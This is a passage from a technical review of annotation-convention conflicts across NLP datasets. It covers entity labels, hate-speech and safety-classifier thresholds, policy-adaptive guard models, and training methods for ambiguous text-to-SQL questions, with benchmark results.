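| PreCo | 58.8 | 50.3 | 87.8 | 57.3 |
| All three, with added singletons | 79.6 | 78.2 | 87.5 | 62.9 |

The joint model did about as well on each training dataset as the model trained on that dataset alone, much like the Llama model trained on both AmbiQT and Ambrosia. It had evidently learned three sets of rules and how to select the right one based on the text.

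Learning three annotation conventions gave a model little help with others. Toshniwal and colleagues compared a model trained on OntoNotes with a joint model trained on three of their eight datasets. On the five unseen datasets, the joint model scored only 2 points higher, and most of that gain came from one of them, a set of quiz questions. The average they emphasise, which rose from 60.3% to 70.0%, also includes the three datasets used to train the joint model.

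The quiz questions also show how much a shared convention can matter. The model trained on LitBank's 80 documents scored 50.5% on them, ahead of the models trained on PreCo (46.5%) and OntoNotes (36.4%). When the researchers scored only groups with at least two mentions, it came last, with 41.2%, so its advantage came from singletons rather than from linking mentions better. This is probably because LitBank and the quiz dataset restrict annotation to similar kinds of thing, so the model had learned what to mark.

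Changing which mentions are scored can affect a result as much as changing the model. Toshniwal and colleagues' model trained on OntoNotes scored 44.0% on PreCo. Porada, who left singletons (entities mentioned only once) out of the scoring, reports 64.5% on the same measure for LingMess, also trained on OntoNotes and tested on PreCo. The two models have different designs, but both are built on the language model Longformer, so much of the 20-point difference probably comes from the singletons.

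### When one label has several meanings

Named entity recognition means marking names in a text and giving each a type, such as person or location. In-domain scores are high. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to an F1 of 93.9% on CoNLL-2003, a set of 1990s Reuters news stories, and 91.3% on OntoNotes, which has name labels as well as coreference groups. Language models tend to give names the wrong type, which they attribute to a mismatch between the models' knowledge and the datasets' detailed guidelines.

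Datasets often use the same label for different things. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Boundaries*, collected 54 English and Chinese datasets and looked for such conflicts in two ways. They trained a small BERT model on one dataset and tested it on another with the same label, and they searched for names that had received different labels in different datasets. They found four main kinds of conflict:

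- Scope: "location" may cover both Times Square and Paris, or only places that aren't countries, cities or other political units.
- Span: annotators may include more or fewer of the words around an item.
- Kind of mention: most datasets count only names such as "Jack Smith" as persons, but ACE 2005 also counts "a hunter" and "he".
- Level of detail: if a dataset has labels for both "person" and "writer", its "person" label really means any other person.

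The clearest example is the label LOC. In CoNLL-2003 it includes countries and cities, whereas OntoNotes has a separate label for those and uses LOC for places such as mountains and rivers. A model trained on CoNLL-2003 found 65.1% of the LOC names in OntoNotes, but only 4.6% of the names it labeled LOC were correct, because it also marked countries and cities. A model trained on OntoNotes found only 1.2% of the LOC names in CoNLL-2003, many of which are places like New Zealand and Minnesota, though 64.5% of the names it labeled LOC were correct. The F1 scores were 8.7% and 2.4%, respectively. These precision and recall figures are what one would expect from models that had learned their own dataset's definition. BERT models trained and tested on the same dataset score above 90% on both.

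To fix the conflicts, Yang, Zhao and colleagues had four students with annotation experience rename the labels, which took about 80 hours in total. The students didn't relabel any texts. They split labels with several meanings into separate types with descriptive names, such as "general mention of person", and ended up with more than 400 types. The researchers then chose about 52,000 varied training examples from the 1.4 million available and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, B2NER. They tested it on 14 datasets that it hadn't been trained on, using exact matching. F1 scores in per cent:

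| Model | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2NER | 69.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 |
| B2NER without the standardised labels | 62.4 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| B2NER with dataset names instead | 60.5 | 57.0 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4, prompted with the standardised labels | 60.1 | 55.5 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4, prompted with the original labels | 53.0 | 50.6 | 51.8 |

Standardising the labels raised B2NER's average by 4.6 points, with most of the gain in English. Adding each dataset's name to the prompt instead made results worse than making neither change. This makes sense because the name lets a model learn each dataset's rules separately, which doesn't help with a dataset it has never seen.

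Some or all of B2NER's 4.6-point gain may have come from clearer label names in the test prompts rather than from more consistent training labels. GPT-4, which the study didn't train on these datasets, gained 6.0 points from the new label names alone. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects for B2NER.

Better labels still left many annotation conventions unstated. In one dataset of restaurant queries, the phrase "open right now" in "any restaurants open right now" is labeled as the opening hours. B2NER gave a different answer that the researchers considered reasonable, but it lost credit. They found many such errors and doubt that written descriptions could easily prevent them, because the rules are small, numerous and specific to each dataset.

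### Old rules on recent news

In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2023) made a new test set to see what happens on newer texts annotated under the same rules. The CoNLL-2003 test set consists almost entirely of Reuters stories from 5 to 7 December 1996. Liu and Ritter collected Reuters stories from the same three days in 2020 and annotated them in the style of the original.

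The two annotators also labelled articles from the 1996 test set, mixed in with the new ones, to check that they were applying the old rules in the old way. Their labels for the old articles matched the original labels with an F1 of 95.5%, and they agreed at 96.2% on the articles that both had labelled. The check matters because, as with OntoGUM, a new group of annotators might have drifted from the original convention without noticing, which could have caused any drop in scores on the new articles.

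They then fine-tuned more than 20 models on the original training set and tested them on both years. Average F1 over five runs, in per cent, for five of them:

| Model | 1996 stories | 2020 stories |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0 | 72.6 |
| BERT-large | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| T5-3B | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| LUKE | 94.3 | 95.3 |

When the annotation rules stayed the same, RoBERTa and the largest T5 model did not score lower after 24 years of new people, companies and events. BERT-large's score across all labels fell by 2 points. By contrast, a change in what LOC means reduced BERT's score for that label to below 10%.

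Input shift did hurt older models. BiLSTM-CRF, a neural network from before BERT, lost 18 points, although its score on the 1996 stories was close to BERT-large's. Liu and Ritter found evidence against one explanation, that researchers had tuned their models to the 1996 test set over the years. Such tuning would have made improvements carry over only partly to the new stories, but each extra point on the 1996 stories came with 2.7 extra points on the 2020 ones. They also tested whether models lost points because they had learned from old text before fine-tuning. When they retrained one older system, ELMo, on news from 2016 to 2019, its relative loss shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%. A base model trained on more recent text therefore seems to depend less on the fine-tuning examples to recognise new names.

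Liu and Ritter kept the news agency, the language and the days of the year the same, so their result doesn't extend to every change of input. They point out that newer kinds of text, such as tweets, could still lower performance.

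## Different thresholds for hate speech and unsafe content

Datasets of hate speech and unsafe content often use the same label name but apply it at different levels of severity. Their annotators may agree that one post is worse than another and still disagree on whether either is bad enough to label. This conflict is sometimes simpler than those over names and coreference, because moving a single threshold can remove much of it.

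### One model with two thresholds

Companies that run chatbots often use a guard model, a classifier that checks users' prompts and the chatbot's responses for unsafe content. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents three guard models, made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 1.19 million examples. Most guard models use only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Qwen3Guard adds a third, "controversial", for content that counts as harmful in some contexts or under some organisations' rules but not others.

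The user decides what to do with controversial content. Strict mode counts it as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe. The model gives the same output in both modes, so any difference in score comes from the borderline cases alone. The F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter version on English prompts, in per cent, with averages calculated for each mode:

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
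| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Strict mode is 15 points better on Aegis and 12 points worse on OpenAI Moderation. The mode hardly matters on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, presumably because few of their prompts are borderline.

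The scores also limit what share of the controversial prompts in each benchmark can be labelled unsafe. F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged prompts, divided by the number flagged plus the number labelled unsafe. If switching from loose to strict mode flags n more prompts, k of which are labelled unsafe, the numerator grows by 2k and the denominator by n, so the new F1 is a weighted average of the old F1 and 2k/n. On OpenAI Moderation, F1 fell to 68.8%, so 2k/n is below 68.8% and at most 34% of the controversial prompts are labelled unsafe. On Aegis, F1 rose to 91.4%, so at least 46% are. However, the two benchmarks contain different prompts, so OpenAI Moderation may have milder borderline cases as well as a more lenient rule.

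Other guard models show a similar trade-off. WildGuard-7B scored 89.4% on Aegis and 72.1% on OpenAI Moderation, while ShieldGemma-9B scored 70.3% and 82.1%, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the benchmark.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has a reported average of 90.0%, ahead of 87.0% for its closest competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. The Qwen Team states under the results that it used the better mode for each benchmark. With either mode alone, Qwen3Guard averages about 86%, slightly below PolyGuard. A user with a new policy would need to label some examples under that policy before choosing the better mode this way.

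The mode matters much less for judging chatbots' responses. For the smallest Qwen3Guard, switching modes changed F1 by at most 2.4 points on any of the seven English response benchmarks. Responses may include fewer borderline cases because they either give harmful help or don't, whereas a prompt may only touch on a sensitive subject.

### Where the borderline label came from

The Qwen Team had few examples that anyone had labelled controversial. In early experiments, it noticed that the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in the training set moves a model's boundary, so that some borderline prompts change sides. It used this effect to find borderline examples:

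1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. On one half, train models with two different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, chosen so that one flags content readily and the other rarely.
3. Have both label the other half, and mark an example as controversial wherever they disagree.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then helped to correct errors in the labels.

The ratio also matters for models other than Qwen3Guard. Two groups could follow identical written rules and still produce models with different thresholds, only because one group collected a higher proportion of harmful examples. A difference in threshold therefore doesn't prove that the groups had different conventions.

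Because of this procedure, the controversial label marks examples near the boundary in the Qwen Team's own data, which may not be the ones other organisations disagree about. The two modes help if another policy is stricter or more lenient in every category, but they can't match one that is stricter about insults and doesn't cover copyright, which is one of Qwen3Guard's safety categories.

### What goes into a definition of hate speech

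Definitions of hate speech differ in more than severity. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down 20 definitions from research, social networks, official documents and chatbots into 14 elements. All the definitions describe problematic content and a target, which may be a group or an individual. Only some mention possible consequences or say that hate can be implicit, for example through irony or coded language.

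Melis and colleagues then recombined the elements into new definitions and put these in the prompts of three fairly small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 XL. The choice of definition changed the scores, but not consistently across models and datasets. More detailed definitions sometimes made a model miss less hate speech and sometimes mainly reduced false alarms. Putting a definition in the prompt can therefore move a model's threshold, but the direction was hard to predict with these models. Newer models may follow a definition more reliably.

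### Ten questions and a decision tree

If definitions of hate speech share most of their elements, a system could detect those elements and then apply a dataset's rule to them. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *xList-Hate*. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises anyone, calls for exclusion or violence, or only quotes someone else's hateful words. The model gets each question in a separate prompt and is never asked whether the text is hate speech.

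A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no branches, then turns the ten answers into a verdict. The researchers trained the tree on one dataset's labels. A tree trained on labels that follow a narrow rule might flag only calls for violence, while one trained on a broader rule might also flag insults aimed at a protected group. Only the tree learns the dataset's rule, and the language model's answers stay the same.

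Girón and colleagues compared this checklist with ordinary fine-tuning and with a prompt that only asked whether the text was hate speech. They trained on three datasets: Measuring Hate Speech (which has a broad definition), HateXplain, and posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They used ETHOS and HateCheck only for testing. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is equal to guessing. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B, the largest of eight models. The prompt used no training labels, and its averages are calculated from its scores on the individual datasets.

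| Training labels | Tested on | Prompt alone | Checklist | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Same dataset | 0.679 | 0.846 | 0.913 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Four others | 0.778 | 0.870 | 0.889 |
| HateXplain | Same dataset | 0.605 | 0.837 | 0.915 |
| HateXplain | Four others | 0.796 | 0.883 | 0.864 |
| Stormfront | Same dataset | 0.806 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| Stormfront | Four others | 0.746 | 0.846 | 0.862 |

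Fine-tuning always scored higher than the checklist in-domain. Out of domain, the checklist scored higher only when the training labels came from HateXplain. Across eight models and three training datasets, fine-tuning had the higher out-of-domain average in 16 of 24 comparisons, including all eight with labels from Measuring Hate Speech. The checklist had its largest lead with Mistral 24B. The fine-tuned version of that model scored 0.924 on HateXplain but averaged 0.658 on the other datasets, where the checklist averaged 0.901.

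These results are less favourable to the checklist than the paper's abstract, which emphasises AUC on other datasets as a percentage of AUC on the training dataset. A lower AUC on the training dataset raises this percentage. With Llama 3 1B and labels from Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist averaged 108% and fine-tuning averaged 99%, although the fine-tuned model had the higher AUC on every dataset.

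Gemma's fine-tuned versions also beat the plain prompt out of domain in all three cases, whereas other hate-speech studies found severe losses, such as the 54-point fall in macro-F1 that Paschalides and colleagues reported. The difference is partly due to the use of AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks texts, not on the threshold for flagging them. Suppose a detector gives every hateful post in HateXplain a score of 0.9, every offensive one 0.6 and every normal one 0.1. Its AUC is 1.0 whether or not offensive posts count as hateful. But if it flags everything above 0.5, its F1 is 100% when offensive posts count as hateful and only 68% when they don't. Girón and colleagues chose AUC partly because a user can reset the threshold with a small amount of labelled data. Their results show that much of what a model learns about hate speech carries over to other datasets, but not that its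 yes-or-no verdicts do.

The checklist's large lead over the plain prompt should also be read with caution, because each of its ten questions came with an explanation and worked examples, while the plain prompt had neither. A single prompt with a full definition and examples might have closed some of the gap.

### Merging datasets with different labels

Merging many datasets gives a model more varied examples, but someone has to decide how to combine their labels. Dang and colleagues combined sixteen datasets in four languages under two labels, "hate" and "neutral". They counted the offensive posts in HateXplain and two other datasets as hate, along with all the abusive posts in a fourth. After this relabeling, the share of hateful examples ranges from 6% in Chileno, a Spanish dataset, to 83% in AHSD, an English one.

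They warn that this simplification may inflate recall on datasets whose original label was broader. Dividing "abusive" into hateful and merely offensive also requires rereading the posts, whereas "hateful" and "offensive" can be combined without doing so. A merged dataset therefore tends to end up with the broadest rule among the datasets it combines.

When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on seven of the datasets, its macro-F1 on AHSD was 49.4%. Fine-tuning on all sixteen, including AHSD's own training examples, raised it to 91.4%. The full mixture also added six other English datasets, so the gain can't be attributed to AHSD's labels alone. But after fine-tuning on only seven datasets, BERT hadn't learned a version of "hate" that fitted AHSD.

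In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) kept the original labels instead. They turned 36 English datasets into about 650,000 questions and answers, such as whether a text should be classified as "hateful", and fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on all of them. The resulting model, HIPPO, averaged 70.3% on 17 test tasks from nine of the datasets. Their separate models, each fine-tuned on one dataset, averaged 68.0%, and the base model averaged 50.4% with the same prompts.

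To test HIPPO on unfamiliar datasets, Edman and colleagues trained nine more versions, each without one of the nine datasets, and tested each version on the dataset it hadn't seen. The average was 56.4%, so about 30% of the gain over the base model remained (6.0 of 19.9 points). On 6 of the 17 tasks, the version trained without the dataset did worse than the base model:

| Task | Base model | Trained without the dataset | Trained on this dataset alone |
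|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval19-A | 58.1 | 52.5 | 55.7 |
| HatEval19-B | 33.3 | 29.3 | 77.8 |
| HASOC19-A | 71.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| HASOC19-C | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.3 |
| OffensEval20-B | 72.8 | 66.2 | 62.3 |
| ParaDetox | 48.0 | 46.4 | 65.2 |

The tasks in HatEval19-B, HASOC19-C and OffensEval20-B all involve deciding whether a hateful or offensive text has a target. Edman and colleagues suggest that different guidelines or ways of collecting texts may have caused the losses on these three. In HatEval19, 51% of the training examples are targeted, compared with 85% in HASOC19 and 88% in OffensEval20. However, on HASOC19-C and OffensEval20-B, even a model trained only on the dataset's own labels did worse than the base model, which other datasets' guidelines can't explain. Those guidelines could explain the result on HatEval19-B, where training on the dataset's own labels helped a lot, but one of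 the two questions in that task had no counterpart in the other datasets.

Keeping the original labels doesn't remove the conflict between them. HIPPO's prompts name a category without defining it, because the guidelines for many of the datasets weren't available. If two datasets define "hateful" differently, the model is trained on the same question with different answers, and the style of the text is its only clue to which definition applies. When Edman and colleagues found the same text in two datasets with conflicting labels, they kept the label "hateful or offensive", which again favours the broader rule. This affected only 75 examples, but that count excludes similar texts with conflicting labels.

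### Image filters that get a different policy

Some guard models accept a written policy along with the content, so researchers can create convention shift with almost no input shift by changing only the policy. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. They took images that break common safety rules and used an image editor to make a harmless version of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled all the images under five policies. L1 permits every image, while under L5, which forbids even a kiss, 59% of the images are unsafe.

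The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that reads images and text, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. The scores are F1 in per cent, except that L1 uses accuracy because it has no unsafe images:

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
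| Fine-tuned on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The model trained on L1 learned to label everything safe. This is the most extreme result, but it isn't very informative. Every training example had the same answer, so the model could learn to give that answer without using the image or the policy.

The model trained on L5 is a fairer test. It gained 14 points under its own policy, improved slightly under L3 and L4, and lost only 7 points under L1 and 1 point under L2. Piao and colleagues describe these losses as severe, but the results fit the general pattern of a large gain in-domain and little change elsewhere, rather than a collapse.

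The base model wasn't good at following the policies either. It labeled fewer than half the images safe under L1, although that policy made all of them safe. Under L5 it scored 70.3%, lower than the 74% a model would get by flagging every image. So this experiment can't show that fine-tuning destroyed an ability to follow policies, because the base model had little of that ability to begin with.

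*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) measures that ability more directly in a larger test, which pairs 265 images with an average of 7.55 policies each. One policy might allow nudity in medical teaching, while another forbids it everywhere. Nearly every image is acceptable under some of its policies and not under others. To label the images, language models first recorded facts about each one, such as whether it shows a weapon, and a program then applied each policy to those facts. When an image's label changes, the cause is therefore the policy and not a second annotator's opinion.

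Their Policy Shift Score gives credit only when a model changes its verdict correctly as the policy changes for the same image. Averages over the two halves of the benchmark, in per cent:

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
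| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changed its verdict correctly. A model can get a respectable F1 by flagging nearly everything. Qwen2.5-VL 3B, for example, had an F1 of 65.9% and an accuracy of 50.0% on one half of the benchmark, which implies that only about 2% of its verdicts correctly passed an image.

Piao and colleagues designed SafeGuard-VL-RL's training to help models adapt to new policies. Its score of 4.0% suggests that success on one test of adaptability may not carry over to another.

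Song and colleagues trained the last model in the table, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on images whose labels changed with the policy. Even so, its F1 fell from 86.8% on policies of the kind it had trained on to 67.0% on new ones. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 rose from 67.0% to 74.2%, so the new policies weren't harder for every model.

### Benchmark labels that don't fit a written policy

The labels in benchmarks used to test guard models can also conflict with written safety policies. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov et al., 2026) examines cases where benchmark labels differed from the verdicts of a system that applies the policies of OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. In several cases, annotators had labelled a response "safe" that, in the researchers' view, broke a policy. A model that followed the policies perfectly would lose points on every such response, though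 a few selected examples can't show how common these labels are.

Some of these mismatches may be labelling errors and others may come from annotators who followed a different rule, but the two are hard to tell apart. One response in JailJudge, a benchmark of attempts to trick chatbots into harmful answers, recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes and is labelled "safe". Suleymanov and colleagues call the label incorrect because the MLCommons policy forbids false information presented as fact. An annotator checking for responses that help with crimes or weapons could reasonably have labelled it safe.

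Their system, CourtGuard, judges responses under whatever policy the user provides. It retrieves relevant passages from the policy, has one language model argue that the response is a threat and another that it isn't, then has a third give the verdict. None of the models needs fine-tuning. When the researchers gave the version based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b both sets of policies instead of only the MLCommons one, its accuracy on JailJudge rose from 84.0% to 88.7%. The models and the procedure were the same, so the gain came from the added policies.

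The researchers also replaced the safety policies with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. CourtGuard then judged 90 of 100 edits correctly, compared with 86 for gpt-oss-20b alone. This is evidence that a system can switch to a very different rule without retraining, but a lead of four edits is too small to show that the debate helped.

### Is keeping the training policy a failure?

A model fails if it applies a different policy from the one the user supplies. Piao and colleagues describe an example from QwenGuard, an earlier image guardrail. The policy in the prompt said that a gun in a museum exhibit was safe, but QwenGuard flagged a revolver in a museum-like display on the grounds that firearms violated "the policy". It had evidently stopped using some of what was in its prompt. When the researchers asked it how many cars were approaching in a street scene and told it to reply with only a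 letter, it wrote a safety assessment instead.

The same behaviour isn't obviously a failure if nobody supplies another policy. Qwen3Guard's instructions contain the Qwen Team's own safety categories. When the model uses them to flag a prompt that OpenAI Moderation's annotators passed, it has followed its instructions. The result is scored as an error because the benchmark's makers had a different rule, which the model never saw. As in the earlier example of 1,000 texts, a model can be right on every clear case and still lose many points on the borderline ones.

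A filter that blocks posts its users' rules allow is a bad filter for those users, whatever policy it learned, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the model recognises harmful content but applies a different threshold, changing the threshold may be enough. One way to check is to refit it on a few labelled examples. A model that can't recognise the content needs better training.

A difference between two policies can excuse a model's errors only on cases where the policies disagree. A model that misses a clear death threat has failed if both policies forbid such threats. An overall F1 score combines these failures with errors that arise only because the policies differ.

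Some cases remain hard to judge even when the user supplies a policy. If the policy doesn't mention a type of content, it seems reasonable for the model to default to the policy it was trained on. A developer may also want certain rules to hold whatever the user writes. For example, images of self-harm are safe under Piao and colleagues' L1, but some developers would want a guard model to flag them anyway, even though it would lose points on the benchmark.

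## Training methods that carry over better

Changing the training method but keeping the same examples can help show why a fine-tuned model fails on a second benchmark. If a model trained with another method scores well there, the examples' labels didn't make the failure unavoidable. The clearest tests use AmbiQT and Ambrosia, where fine-tuning a model to write all the queries directly gave high in-domain scores but almost no transfer.

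### Training only one step

Saparina and Lapata also built a system that works in three steps:

1. The base Llama 3.1 8B lists the possible readings of a question in English.
2. A fine-tuned version of Llama receives the question and the list, and either adds readings or states that none are missing.
3. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, without further training, turns each reading into SQL.

Only the version of Llama that adds missing readings is trained on a benchmark. To make its training examples, the researchers ran the query for each listed reading and compared the results with those of the accepted queries. If an accepted result was absent, they trained Llama to write the missing reading. For example, the base model might take "return the rating of each hotel" to mean only the number of stars. The missing readings would then be the guests' review scores and the two ratings together.

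AmbiQT has accepted queries but no readings in English. The researchers therefore had Llama rewrite each question with the name of one column or the other, and kept only the examples for which the SQL writer could produce both accepted queries. The results, as full coverage in per cent:

| Source of the readings | Tested on AmbiQT | Tested on Ambrosia |
|---|---|---|
| Base Llama's list alone | 26.0 | 16.9 |
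| List plus additions learned from AmbiQT | 53.2 | 18.8 |
| List plus additions learned from Ambrosia | 30.0 | 30.5 |

The system transfers better than direct fine-tuning but performs worse in-domain. Models fine-tuned directly on AmbiQT scored 63.2% on AmbiQT and 0.4% on Ambrosia, while those fine-tuned directly on Ambrosia scored 66.4% on Ambrosia and 10.2% on AmbiQT.

Most of the better transfer comes from leaving the base model unchanged. The list it writes without any training already gives 16.9% on Ambrosia. What the system learned from AmbiQT adds only 1.9 points there, compared with 27.2 points on AmbiQT itself, so 7% of the gain carries over. When the system learns from Ambrosia instead, about 29% of the gain carries over to AmbiQT (4.0 of 13.6 points), though this figure is rough because the final Ambrosia score comes from the smaller test set. The pattern was the same with other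 base models. With additions learned from AmbiQT, Gemma 2 9B improved from 17.3% to 55.9% on AmbiQT but only from 2.9% to 5.3% on Ambrosia.

The design also avoids the collapse that direct fine-tuning caused, because the trained step can only add readings and so can't make the system stop after two. However, wrong readings also stay in the list. When trained on Ambrosia, the system had a precision of only 26.3% on Ambrosia and 35.3% on AmbiQT. Having the base model review its own list didn't solve this, because it removed correct readings too. Full coverage fell from 26.0% to 13.9% on AmbiQT and from 16.9% to 5.9% on Ambrosia.

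### Rewarding results instead of copying queries

Saparina and Lapata got much better transfer with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and the training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Their version, IntentRL, starts from Qwen3 4B. For each training question, the model makes 16 attempts. In each attempt it reasons about what the question could mean, then gives up to five readings with a query for each. The program runs the queries and calculates one of two rewards:

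ambiguous question: reward = accepted answers found / all accepted answers

unambiguous question: reward = accepted answers found / answers given

The reward is recall for ambiguous questions and precision for the rest. For example, the ambiguous question "Where are the clinics located?" has three accepted answers: the neighborhood, the city, and the two together. An attempt that returns the neighborhood, the city and the phone number gets a reward of 2/3. An attempt that returns all three accepted answers plus the phone number gets 1, because recall doesn't penalize wrong answers. If the question had asked only for the neighborhood, returning the neighborhood and the city would get 1/2, and returning the neighborhood alone would get 1.

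The program then compares each reward with the average for the 16 attempts at the same question. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all 16 get the same reward, the program skips the question because there is nothing to learn from the comparison.

Supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing the recorded query token by token, including phrasing that doesn't affect the result. IntentRL gives the same reward to any query that returns the right result, so copying Ambrosia's templates earns no extra reward. Conventions that do change the result, such as Ambrosia's use of exact matches for a venue's stated size, still affect the reward.

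IntentRL reached 74.1% full coverage on Ambrosia and 49.1% on AmbiQT, which it had never trained on. The supervised version of the same model reached 58.8% and 9.1%. IntentRL gained 70.3 points over the base model on Ambrosia and 39.8 points on AmbiQT, so it kept 57% of its gain. The supervised version kept none. IntentRL also beat the prompted Qwen3 235B on AmbiQT by 11 points.

This is good evidence that Ambrosia's labels didn't make the supervised model's failure on AmbiQT inevitable. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, the training data left the model's behaviour on AmbiQT underspecified, and the two methods produced different behaviour.

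But training on Ambrosia and testing on AmbiQT is the easier direction, because a third query doesn't lower full coverage on AmbiQT. Training on AmbiQT and testing on Ambrosia would be harder, because every AmbiQT question has two accepted answers, so the model would never be rewarded for a third reading. Saparina and Lapata used AmbiQT only for testing, so it is unknown whether IntentRL would carry over in that direction.

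Results on a third dataset, Abg-CoQA, show the drawback of not penalising extra answers. The dataset contains conversations about a short passage, in which a question such as "What is his name?" may refer to a husband or a son. On the ambiguous questions, IntentRL had a full coverage of 61.0%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the base model's score from 35.8% to 20.3% when the models answered without giving readings, even though the test was in-domain, because the fine-tuned model had learned to give only one answer. On the unambiguous questions, however, IntentRL's precision was 40.7%, almost the same as before training, compared with 70.6% for the supervised model.

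### Other differences between the two training runs

IntentRL's success on Ambrosia depends on the mix of training questions as well as the reward. Ambrosia's training set has 2,380 unambiguous questions and 1,026 ambiguous ones. Saparina and Lapata repeated each ambiguous question about seven times, so that ambiguous questions outnumbered the others three to one. Without this repetition, but with the same rewards, full coverage on Ambrosia fell from 74.1% to 9.2%, while precision on ambiguous questions rose from 77.5% to 85.0%. The model had learned to give one careful answer, since that usually earned a full reward.

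Similarly, changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in Qwen3Guard's training data moved the model's boundary between the two. In both cases, the model learned an unwritten rule from the proportions of its training set. But the proportions can't explain the gap between IntentRL and the supervised version, because both trained on the balanced set.

Two other differences might explain part of it:

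- Reasoning: IntentRL wrote out its reasoning before answering. The supervised model didn't, because Ambrosia has no recorded reasoning to copy.
- Learning rate: this number sets the size of each change to the model's parameters. It was 0.00002 for the supervised model and 0.0000005 for IntentRL, a fortyfold difference. Larger changes may have erased more of what the base model could do.

The experiment therefore compares two complete training recipes, not just two objectives. A supervised run with a lower learning rate, or one trained on reasoning written by another model, would help separate the causes.

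It seems unlikely that copying Ambrosia's English readings tied the supervised model to their wording. A version trained to write only queries had a full coverage of 66.4% on Ambrosia, better than the version that also wrote readings. IntentRL did about equally well with readings (74.1%) and without them (71.8%). These comparisons are all in-domain, so they don't show what helped on AmbiQT.

Supervised fine-tuning also helped on AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, some of which have several answers. It raised F1 from 6.3% to 11.2% on ambiguous questions and from 9.7% to 16.1% on unambiguous ones, while IntentRL reached 13.6% and 16.5%. The models apparently trained on AmbigQA's own examples, so these results don't test transfer. All the scores are low because the models had to answer from memory, and a model that recognises every reading of a question still fails if it doesn't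 know the facts.

### A system with no training

Yin and colleagues compared IntentRL with their own system, AIR, which needs no fine-tuning. AIR asks a language model for the most likely reading of a question. It then shows the model that reading and asks for a different one, and repeats this until the model finds no more or has given five. AIR writes and runs a query for each reading, drops any whose result duplicates another's, and asks the user to choose among the rest.

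The researchers tested both systems with the full database in the prompt and with only its schema, without the stored data. AIR used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores are in per cent:

| System | Ambrosia F1, full database | Ambrosia F1, schema only | AmbiQT F1, full database | AmbiQT F1, schema only | AmbiQT full coverage, full database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentRL | 78.6 | 61.8 | 59.4 | 57.0 | 52.5 |
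| AIR | 72.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 43.9 |

The Ambrosia scores cover all 440 test questions, most of them unambiguous, and include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with IntentRL's 74.1%.

Without the stored data, IntentRL lost 21% of its F1 on Ambrosia but only 4% on AmbiQT. Yin and colleagues suggest that it had learned shortcuts that depend on the data. If so, IntentRL also learned patterns specific to Ambrosia, even though it transfers better.

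Part of the loss arises because a model can't be sure how a database stores a phrase without seeing the data. The accepted queries for Ambrosia's question about banquet halls look for the exact text "Banquet Hall", while AmbiQT's question about singers doesn't depend on any stored text. A plain prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no training on Ambrosia, also lost 10% of its F1 there. AIR lost 7%, but it could still run its queries on the full database and try again after an error. With the much smaller gpt-oss-20b, AIR lost 13%. So learned shortcuts may account for some of IntentRL's loss, but probably not all of it.

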